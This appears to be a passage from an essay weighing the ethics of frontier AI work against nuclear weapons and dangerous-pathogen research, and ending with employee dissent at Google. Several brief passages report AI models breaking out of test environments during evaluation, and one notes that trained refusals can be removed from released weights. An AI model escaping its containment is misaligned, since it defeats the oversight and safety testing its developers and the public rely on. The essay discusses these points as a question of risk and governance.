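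On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. He warned of bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but called his letter merely a precaution and promised to cable if the Americans decided anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the American papers.

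The cable finally went to Paris on March 31. It proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

Joliot decided to publish. According to Weart, the French doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by only two refugees. The French also might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. And they had read an American press release and wrongly concluded that a group in Washington had already announced the crucial result. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it would have to include every laboratory able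 to work on the question. By then he had sent off an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Its publication on April 22 led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

A year later, secrecy worked. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, persuaded American journals to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks he had stopped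 all sensitive publication without government involvement. France was collapsing at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Szilard is a poor precedent for refusing dangerous research. He wanted the work to go ahead among people he trusted, and he helped get the American government involved. But his campaign is good evidence against the belief that withholding anything is pointless because others will soon find it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, but the Germans did not correct their mistake. The campaign failed in 1939 in large part because of who was asking. Weart suggests that the French would have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

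### When the rival drops out

Many physicists joined the American bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944, at Los Alamos, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remark that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting on America's side. Rotblat already doubted that Germany could finish a bomb, since the Americans were taking so long with far greater resources. But he kept working because he feared that the Germans might find a shortcut, according to his remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*.

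Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before, and he asked to leave Los Alamos. The intelligence chief there produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in it, and the chief admitted it was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Because his colleagues didn't know his reason at the time, nobody knows whether it would have persuaded any of them to leave.

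Rotblat knew from talking to other scientists why they stayed on the bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some believed it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

"The enemy will build it first" can therefore stop being true while the work continues. AI companies have a better claim to this justification than Los Alamos had in late 1944, since their rivals exist and sell competing models. But a project can also continue by replacing one rival with another, as the justification for the atomic bomb shifted from Germany to Japan and then to the Soviet Union. Someone who says she works on frontier models only because of a particular competitor should notice if she starts naming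 a different one to justify the same job. She also shouldn't wait until she is certain that the original competitor is no longer a threat, because almost any rival might find a shortcut.

The argument has another weakness when applied to AI, because an American bomb could have deterred Germany from using its own, whereas a superintelligence that its makers can't control would protect nobody. Finishing first helps only if the winner already knows how to control the system or uses the lead to learn how.

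### Asking for restraint after the work is done

Some scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the weapon. In June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues advised against an unannounced attack on Japan in *The Franck Report* and proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but that the danger was now too great for that. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

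In July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) stated that with Germany's defeat the danger of a nuclear attack on America "is averted". Szilard and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless America had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They didn't ask anyone to stop working. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

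The Chicago scientists, like people who make the dual-use defence, thought the wrong lay in using the weapon. But by then they had almost no say in its use, and in August America bombed two cities. At a conference in Hiroshima fifty years later, Rotblat apologised for the bombs and said, "Their use was unjustified. Their making was necessary." The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) reports that the physicist Hans Bethe disagreed about their use, because he believed it had saved Japanese lives by ending the war quickly. Either man could be right, but neither had decided whether to use the bombs. A researcher who says that only misuse of her model would be wrong needs to know who will decide how to use it, and to have some reason to expect those people to listen to her.

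### The hydrogen bomb and Bethe's changes of mind

After the Soviet test, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether America should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium. Deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding more, so only the difficulty of delivering the weapon limited the size of the explosion. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member endorsed such an effort.

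Six members wanted America to commit itself unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge, and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The committee was not acting out of pacifism, since in the same report it urged more work on battlefield atomic weapons and asked the Commission to study increasing the production of bomb material. It objected to the hydrogen bomb because one big enough to be worth building would inevitably kill civilians on an enormous scale, and it knew of no peaceful use for the weapon.

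Six members also answered the argument that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb. They thought an American effort wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and that America's existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written after the government declassified the report, concludes that the committee was basically correct.

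Bethe had opposed the hydrogen bomb too. During the war he had resisted joining the first bomb project for months, but only because he thought it would take too long, according to Physics Today's *Hans in war and peace*. His objection to the hydrogen bomb, quoted in *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005), was that a war fought with it would destroy the liberties people were fighting for. But after Truman's decision he went back to Los Alamos as a consultant. He tried to prove that the bomb was infeasible, failed, and ended up leading the theoretical work on it. He later explained that "if I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would" and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament from inside. He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

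The first half of that explanation fits Bethe badly. Garwin and von Hippel describe his wartime calculations as definitive, and few people could have done the job as well. He did help the cause of disarmament. In 1957 he got the White House to take a nuclear test ban seriously, and his articles helped turn Congress against missile defence systems that could have fuelled the arms race. But he was already famous for his wartime work, so he may not have needed to help build the hydrogen bomb for people to listen to him.

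In 1995, at 88, Hans Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, though not to give up nuclear physics. He said that individuals could influence events by "withholding their skills". The Federation of American Scientists endorsed the appeal, the first time in its fifty years that it had asked scientists to stop such work. Some observers remarked that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of their colleagues.

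### Whether designing weapons is always wrong

The Australian philosopher John Forge goes further than Bethe and thinks all weapons research is wrong, including research on a rifle. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, he argues that because it is wrong to harm people without justification, it is also wrong to knowingly give others the means to do so. A weapons researcher produces a design, which doesn't wear out. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, and sixty years later people were killing civilians with it in Iraq. Physicists developed the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany, and its implosion design contributed to today's thermonuclear weapons.

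In the debate with Galliott, Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to build tanks to fight the Nazis. But Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to suppress uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. Forge concludes that a moral person won't design weapons at all, because no designer can be sure that every use of a weapon will be justified. But in the abstract of his earlier paper *The Morality of weapons research*, he described his account as not absolutist. In the Kalashnikov article, he suggests that scientists might design weapons under immediate threat if they kept the patents and licensed them only until the threat passed, though he concedes that this may be utopian.

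Galliott replies that if responsible people withdraw, less reputable manufacturers will take over. He also thinks AI could make weapons less cruel, for instance by aborting a strike when it recognises a Red Cross symbol. Forge answers that failing to prevent harm isn't blameworthy. That is hard to accept, because if Germany had been close to a bomb in 1942, physicists who could have built a deterrent and refused would have deserved some blame.

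Forge's argument also has a gap. His own standard allows a designer to give people the means to harm when she can reasonably expect those means to prevent at least as much harm as they cause. A weapon could pass that test even if some later uses of it were unjust. Forge shows that such uses are nearly inevitable, but he would also have to show that they cause more harm than the weapon prevents. He might reply that nobody can foresee the total, but that would undercut any claim that it will be bad.

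Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would condemn car designers too. Forge replies that designers are always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, which is what they designed it to do, and that only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer isn't responsible. On this view, a general-purpose AI model isn't a weapon, so Forge's case against weapons research doesn't apply to most frontier work.

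Forge's distinction is probably the best support for the dual-use defence, but it deals only with misuse. Many people at frontier companies fear that an AI could harm people without anyone intending it to. An engineer who builds a dam she thinks has a 10% chance of bursting can't defend herself by saying its primary purpose is to generate electricity.

### Whether frontier training can be separated from the danger

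Franck and colleagues thought governments could prevent nuclear war without giving up most of nuclear physics. The simplest way was to ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make explosives. This would also have ruled out nuclear power, but not the production of radioactive materials for science and industry. With more trust between countries, production could be unlimited while inspectors tracked every pound of uranium. Countries could also agree to dilute purified uranium with other isotopes. The diluted uranium could still run a power plant, but making a bomb from it would require a purification process that would take two or three years to develop. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), an American plan, likewise proposed giving an international agency control of the dangerous activities and leaving other research as free as possible.

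Civilian and military nuclear research were never cleanly separated. In 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. When the General Advisory Committee recommended new reactors in 1949, one of their possible products was tritium, an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb, so the majority added that nobody should treat the reactors as a step towards that bomb. Still, getting from a power plant to a weapon required a slow and expensive stage that inspectors could watch for.

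Frontier training has no obvious stage of that kind. A training run produces one set of weights, and the same skill at finding software flaws helps a company repair its code and an attacker break in. Chips are the closest thing to uranium ore, since they are scarce, expensive and countable. Limiting the computing power allowed in a training run would not affect existing models or small specialised ones, but it would give up the benefits of larger models along with the danger, just as rationing ore would have given up nuclear power. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a bit like diluting uranium, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, usually in far less than two years. Refusals also offer little protection against a model that pursues harmful goals of its own.

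The committee also pointed out in 1949 that nobody could find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work without building and testing one. Similarly, AI companies can use small experiments to forecast how well a large model will perform, but they have to train it to learn what it will actually do. Unlike a bomb, which does nothing until someone sets it off, a model may be dangerous as soon as it is trained. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while the company was still evaluating them.

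Physicists could also rule out some disasters in advance. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the ocean and destroy the world. Hans Bethe showed by calculation that this was impossible, three years before the first test. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

So step 3 of the dual-use defence is true of much AI research but not of frontier training. Someone who builds a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins can defend her work much as a reactor physicist or a medical physicist would. A pretraining engineer can't, because her work creates the benefits and the danger together. That doesn't make her work as bad as working on the hydrogen bomb, which had no known peaceful use, while frontier models have many. But she can't just blame whoever misuses the model. She has to argue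 that the benefits justify the risk, and that her company is entitled to impose that risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Her work may be more like research on dangerous pathogens, which can escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to use them.

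## The comparison with pathogen research

Biologists who study dangerous viruses defend their field much as AI researchers defend theirs. Vaccines and treatments depend on the work, and almost nobody wants to end it. But several times since 1974, biologists or their governments have stopped particular experiments, sometimes before anything had gone wrong. The critics behind these pauses worried about misuse, but some also thought that even well-meaning people in good laboratories shouldn't do certain experiments. This second objection is a problem for the dual-use defence, which holds that any wrong lies in misuse or missing safeguards.

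### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. No such experiment had harmed anyone, and the letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

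The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to use stricter containment for experiments with greater estimated danger, and not to do the most dangerous ones for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued similar rules in June 1976.

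People often hold Asilomar up as a model of scientists governing themselves. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, hardly anyone discussed the people the technology would affect, and the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, he warned colleagues that they were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

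Watson turned out to be largely right about the danger, and NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, since nobody knew this in 1974 and the delay was short. But pausing was unusually easy because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, none had a product to sell, and the scientists had agreed what they were waiting for. A pause in frontier AI would have none of the first three advantages, and people would have to work to reach a similar agreement.

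### The influenza experiments

In late 2011, the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passed from one person to another, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic, so that health authorities would know what to watch for, but critics thought the teams had created that danger themselves.

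That December an American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised manuscripts, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals published both. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he submitted his final version. The researchers, who had the most to gain from resuming, decided for themselves when it was safe to do so and ended the pause in January 2013.

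The next pause came from the government. In 2014, workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. That October, the White House halted new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once officials had a system for reviewing such projects individually. Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as it ended, as if work had continued in the background. Some of that work may have been legitimate, because the government had exempted certain projects and had never restricted private money. But the publications are still a reason to distrust a pause that nobody checks.

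### Two estimates of the danger

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, tried to put a number on the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

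Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of infection from American records of work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. The records showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory working on such a virus for a year will start a pandemic. A pandemic could kill from millions of people to more than a billion, and Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

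Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that his work would start a pandemic far less often than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about how well the records of ordinary laboratories predict the risk at Fouchier's. He argued that the American records covered many kinds of microbe and many laboratories less careful than his own, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs, and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He also doubted that a virus able to spread between ferrets would spread well among people. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these reasons, and the reductions multiply.

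Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If protective equipment, a vaccine and isolation each fail once in a hundred times, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million times. But if once in a thousand times a tired worker breaks the rules, doesn't notice the exposure and goes home with a strain the vaccine doesn't match, all three fail together about a thousand times as often as the multiplication suggests. No laboratory's safety record is long enough to rule this out, let alone to support an estimate longer than the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range seems much more believable, although its upper end assumes a virus that both spreads easily and stays extremely lethal.

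Laboratories keep having accidents. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, the biologists Adamala and Glass cite hundreds of possible releases a year, leading to at least one or two detected infections. Most don't cause outbreaks.

A similar estimate for an AI training run would need the chances that the run produces a model capable of catastrophe, that the model or someone using it attempts one, that it gets past containment, and that nobody can stop it afterwards. Only containment has much of a record. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 test records. But that rate depends on how often someone misconfigures a test, and several safeguards were missing at once, so they didn't fail independently.

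The bigger difficulty is that a laboratory's record covers the same sort of work it will do next year, while the next frontier model will be more capable than any in the record. The estimate would also have to cover everything that happens to the model after training, including theft of its weights. Companies train models to use them, whereas a virus in a freezer poses little danger while it stays there.

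So most people work backwards from an overall figure. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and expects about a hundred frontier training runs before the matter is settled, is assuming an average risk of about 0.1% per run. That is eight million expected deaths per run, more than five times the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. She may think the benefits justify this risk, but she can't defend her work by citing pathogen research's reputation for safety when the risk she assumes would alarm that research's critics.

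### The American rules in late 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaces the old rules. It bars federal agencies from funding work that aims at any of seven outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of producing one, if the outcome could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating an extinct one. The NIH director called this the first explicit prohibition of such research in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

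A project that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding. The lead scientist must declare the possibility in writing and work with a panel at their institution to weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work out of the forbidden category. A single government review body then makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. If a project enters the forbidden category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to do so can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

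This is much stricter than anything a frontier AI company faces, but it has large gaps. The prohibition doesn't cover privately funded research, though institutions that take federal money have to report such work, and separate federal rules on listed dangerous microbes still apply. Purely computational research is also mostly exempt, even when scientists use it to design new organisms. Officials are supposed to set up a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

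Some scientists who wanted tighter rules dislike these. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Lipsitch thinks they could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks their purpose is to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of banning research that helps prevent and treat illness.

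The drafting doesn't inspire confidence, because one passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended in mid-November, and another gives them 180, which end in January 2027. The suspension continues until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the reviews. Similar rules for AI would probably stop some harmless work too. But neither Lipsitch nor the microbiologists' society concludes that scientists should regulate themselves.

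### Mirror life

Biologists have also called off a line of research that had excited many of them, based on an argument about something that doesn't exist.

Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check. If it escaped, it could spread without limit. Most experts think it would take between ten and thirty years to make one.

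Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but for decades the technology seemed too remote to worry about. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria, which they hoped would help them make drugs and understand how life began. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that "everybody" thought the idea was cool, and recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. A team that included the biochemist Kate Adamala won about $4 million to pursue the idea. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives the figure as $3 million, and also names Michael Kay among the researchers who later changed their minds.

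The warning came from outside the project. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman about his fears over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, and none could reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group that included Adamala was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten everyone's survival. When Relman and a colleague took Glass through the arguments, Glass at first thought it couldn't be real. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes.

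On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, Glass, Kay and Inglesby, published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in biological containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, while Lambert's complaint that nobody has proved the dangers of self-improving AI puts it on those who warn of them.

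When they stopped, Adamala and Glass gave up a goal they had worked towards for years, and lost some pride. Adamala said she was embarrassed that she hadn't been the one to raise the risks. Glass had to accept that much of his work over the past 20 years might have prepared the way for a catastrophe. But Zadeh and Ornes mention nobody who lost a job. Both biologists could go on trying to build synthetic cells of the natural kind, and Glass's institute, JCVI, recommends in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that research on mirror molecules continue, because it is valuable to basic science and doesn't directly enable anyone to create mirror bacteria. A pretraining engineer who stopped would have to give up her whole job.

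Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China would lose more by stopping than Adamala or Glass. He has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Adamala thinks research should stop short of that, because the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes could make useful drugs, and that present science is far from able to create a living mirror organism. He may be right, but the people who found it easiest to stop had other work to go to.

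The warning has had results. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects, that several American funders have ruled out paying for mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Think Global Health knows of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. A footnote in the July policy then barred American federal funding for mirror organisms.

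None of this amounts to a worldwide ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't imposed an immediate moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life, which he considered a simple request. Zadeh reports that Lentzos thinks a halt needs "something with teeth", and that funders and publishers are the ones who can supply it. They have much less power over AI companies, which raise their own money and don't have to publish.

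Some biologists think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. He told Ornes that they come "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Immune systems already recognise some sugars that occur in both left- and right-handed forms. Fady wants laboratories to test whether immune cells would detect mirror molecules, and these tests would not bring anyone closer to creating a mirror organism. The warning could turn out to be wrong, as the fears of 1974 largely did.

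The evidence about the danger of mirror life is no better than the evidence about superintelligence, and may well be worse. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium cause harm, while frontier models have already broken out of their test environments. Anyone who supports the halt on mirror life but defends frontier training therefore has to explain how the cases differ. The danger from AI is probably nearer, so timing can't justify treating it more leniently. Neither can competition, which makes AI harder to stop without making it safer. The best answer is that frontier AI has large benefits and mirror life has almost none. That is a serious answer, but someone who gives it has abandoned the dual-use defence and is again weighing benefits against the chance of catastrophe.

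### What the dual-use defence needs

The defence is strongest where a field has made its dangerous work controllable. Civil nuclear power comes closest, and frontier AI is behind both of the older fields on every condition in the table:

| Condition | Civil nuclear work | Pathogen research | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Reactor buildings designed to hold a release, though some accidents have got past them | Four biosafety levels, with regular accidents | Isolated test environments, which models have escaped |
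| Licensing | Governments license reactors and their operators | In the US, registration for listed microbes and conditions on federal grants | The US requires no licence to train a model |
| Separable uses | Partly. Making a bomb takes further work that inspectors can watch for | Often. Researchers can drop one experiment and keep the field | Poor. The same training produces the benefits and the danger |
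| Stopping rules | Regulators can shut a reactor down | Federally funded scientists must halt prohibited work and report it within 24 hours | Companies write their own rules and can change them |
| Independent review | National regulators and international inspectors | Institutional panels and a government review body, for federally funded work | Outside evaluators work by agreement with the company and can't block a training run |
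| Who bears the risk | Mostly people near a plant, unless the material ends up in weapons | Laboratory staff first, then potentially everyone | Potentially everyone from the start |

Suppose frontier AI labs could contain the models they were actually training, a government answerable to the people at risk licensed each training run, and an outside reviewer could stop one. The dual-use defence would then be fairly strong. A pretraining engineer could regard her job much as a reactor engineer does, and if a criminal later misused the model, he would bear most of the blame. Licensing would also weaken the complaint about consent.

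A licence still wouldn't make every project permissible. The scientists who warned about mirror life rejected containment as an answer because one failure could be irreversible. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable superintelligence looks more like creating mirror life than like running a nuclear reactor, so it would need stronger evidence of safety than a licence alone provides.

At present the conditions are mostly missing, so the comparison with nuclear and pathogen research can't justify frontier work. Karnofsky's case for a careful company, or an argument from very large benefits, could still justify some of it. Researchers in those fields earned what trust they have by accepting inspectors, licences and prohibitions, and people still argue over whether the rules are enough. The comparison supports building containment, or testing models for someone with the power to stop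 a run, much better than it supports making the next model more capable. Researchers doing either kind of work can also use it to make specific requests of their employer.

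## Dissent and refusal while staying in the job

Suppose a pretraining engineer asks her employer for better containment, or for an outside reviewer who could stop a training run, and the employer says no. She thinks the work is wrong, but her colleagues listen to her and she has access to models that outsiders can't study. She can leave, or stay and try to change what the company does.

The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying what it sells, and voice means trying to change it by objecting. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even after lorries began to compete with it. The customers who cared most about the service switched to lorries and so stopped complaining, while the government covered the railway's losses. Similarly, when a worried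 engineer resigns from an AI company with eager investors, the resignation does little financial damage and removes one of the people most likely to object.

Objecting works better when managers know the objector could leave, and most frontier researchers could find another job within weeks. Hirschman also pointed out that leaving doesn't free anyone from a harm that falls on the public, so an engineer who quits still has to live with whatever her old team builds. That is a real reason to stay, but it gets stronger as the company gets worse, so it can excuse staying at any company.

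### Moving to safety work

Asking for a transfer is the least confrontational option. The engineer needs a manager who will agree and a safety team that wants her, and safety teams can often use someone who has trained large models. The transfer succeeds if she does safety work that nobody else would have done. In the invented figures used earlier, giving up the pretraining job averts 6,400 expected deaths, while a safety job in the same kind of labour market saves 32,000 lives. On those numbers, most of the gain comes from the new job, so Rogero's doubts about company safety work matter a great deal.

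A researcher who transfers to another team may do much the same work under a new title if that team mostly makes models reliable enough to sell. She can ask what happened the last time the team found something alarming, and whether it is allowed to publish results that embarrass the company.

A researcher who changes roles because she objects to her old job should tell her managers why, since they may not otherwise learn that she objected. One person who joined OpenAI recalled arriving firmly committed to not working on capabilities or anything else harmful, but called the experience unusual because of a relaxed manager and an existing reputation in machine learning. A new graduate could expect managers to be less patient with such a commitment.

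### Dissent on the record

An objection is on the record when a researcher puts it in writing, sends it to somebody who can act on it, and asks for something specific. Her managers can respond to "I'm worried about where this is going" with sympathy alone, but "Please don't start the next run until someone outside the company has tested the containment" calls for a yes or a no. She succeeds if the company changes its plan or gives reasons that she can check. Even a plain refusal has some value, because her managers can't later claim that nobody warned them.

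Managers often respond to dissent by asking for trust. In 2026, when Google was negotiating to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks, many staff objected. According to The Next Web, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, said the main response had been to encourage employees to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. Alex Turner, a research scientist there, spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but Google signed it anyway. According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Turner then publicly called the deal "shameful" and wrote that the company couldn't veto how the military used its models.

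Objections can also become routine and change nothing. James Thomson, a former White House official whose account Hirschman drew on, described how this happened to George Ball, a senior official in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Ball's colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. He felt he had done his duty, they felt they had heard the other side, and the war continued. A safety researcher whose warnings get a respectful hearing before every release should check whether those warnings have ever changed a release.

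### Organising colleagues

A manager can ignore one engineer more easily than a whole team. Organising requires time, a demand that people with different worries can support, and a way to talk that the company doesn't control. Google's staff had all three in 2018, and their campaign is still the example that tech workers cite most.

Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Most staff outside the cloud division learned of it only in February 2018, five months after Google signed. In April about 4,000 people, roughly 5% of full-time employees, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).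 They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire, which gave managers a commercial reason to agree.

About a dozen people resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a petition of their own. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), an executive reportedly told staff on June 1 that Google wouldn't seek to renew the contract. Six days later the company published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It still worked on Maven until the contract expired in 2019, and it said it would continue other work with the military.

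So the staff won most of what they asked for. It is hard to tell which tactic worked, because the letter, the resignations and the academics' petition came within weeks of each other, and a small group of engineers had also been refusing to do related work. The campaign was also lucky, because Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed", as Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's innovation unit, later said.

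The victory didn't last. By 2021 Google was pursuing another large Pentagon contract, and Brown suggested that its leaders were better prepared for a fight with staff this time (Fortune, 2021). In February 2025 the company removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, 2025). When news of the Gemini deal leaked in 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later grew to about 1,000. The company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Maven had continued without Google, and Computer Weekly mentions reports that the US has used it for targeting in the Iran war.

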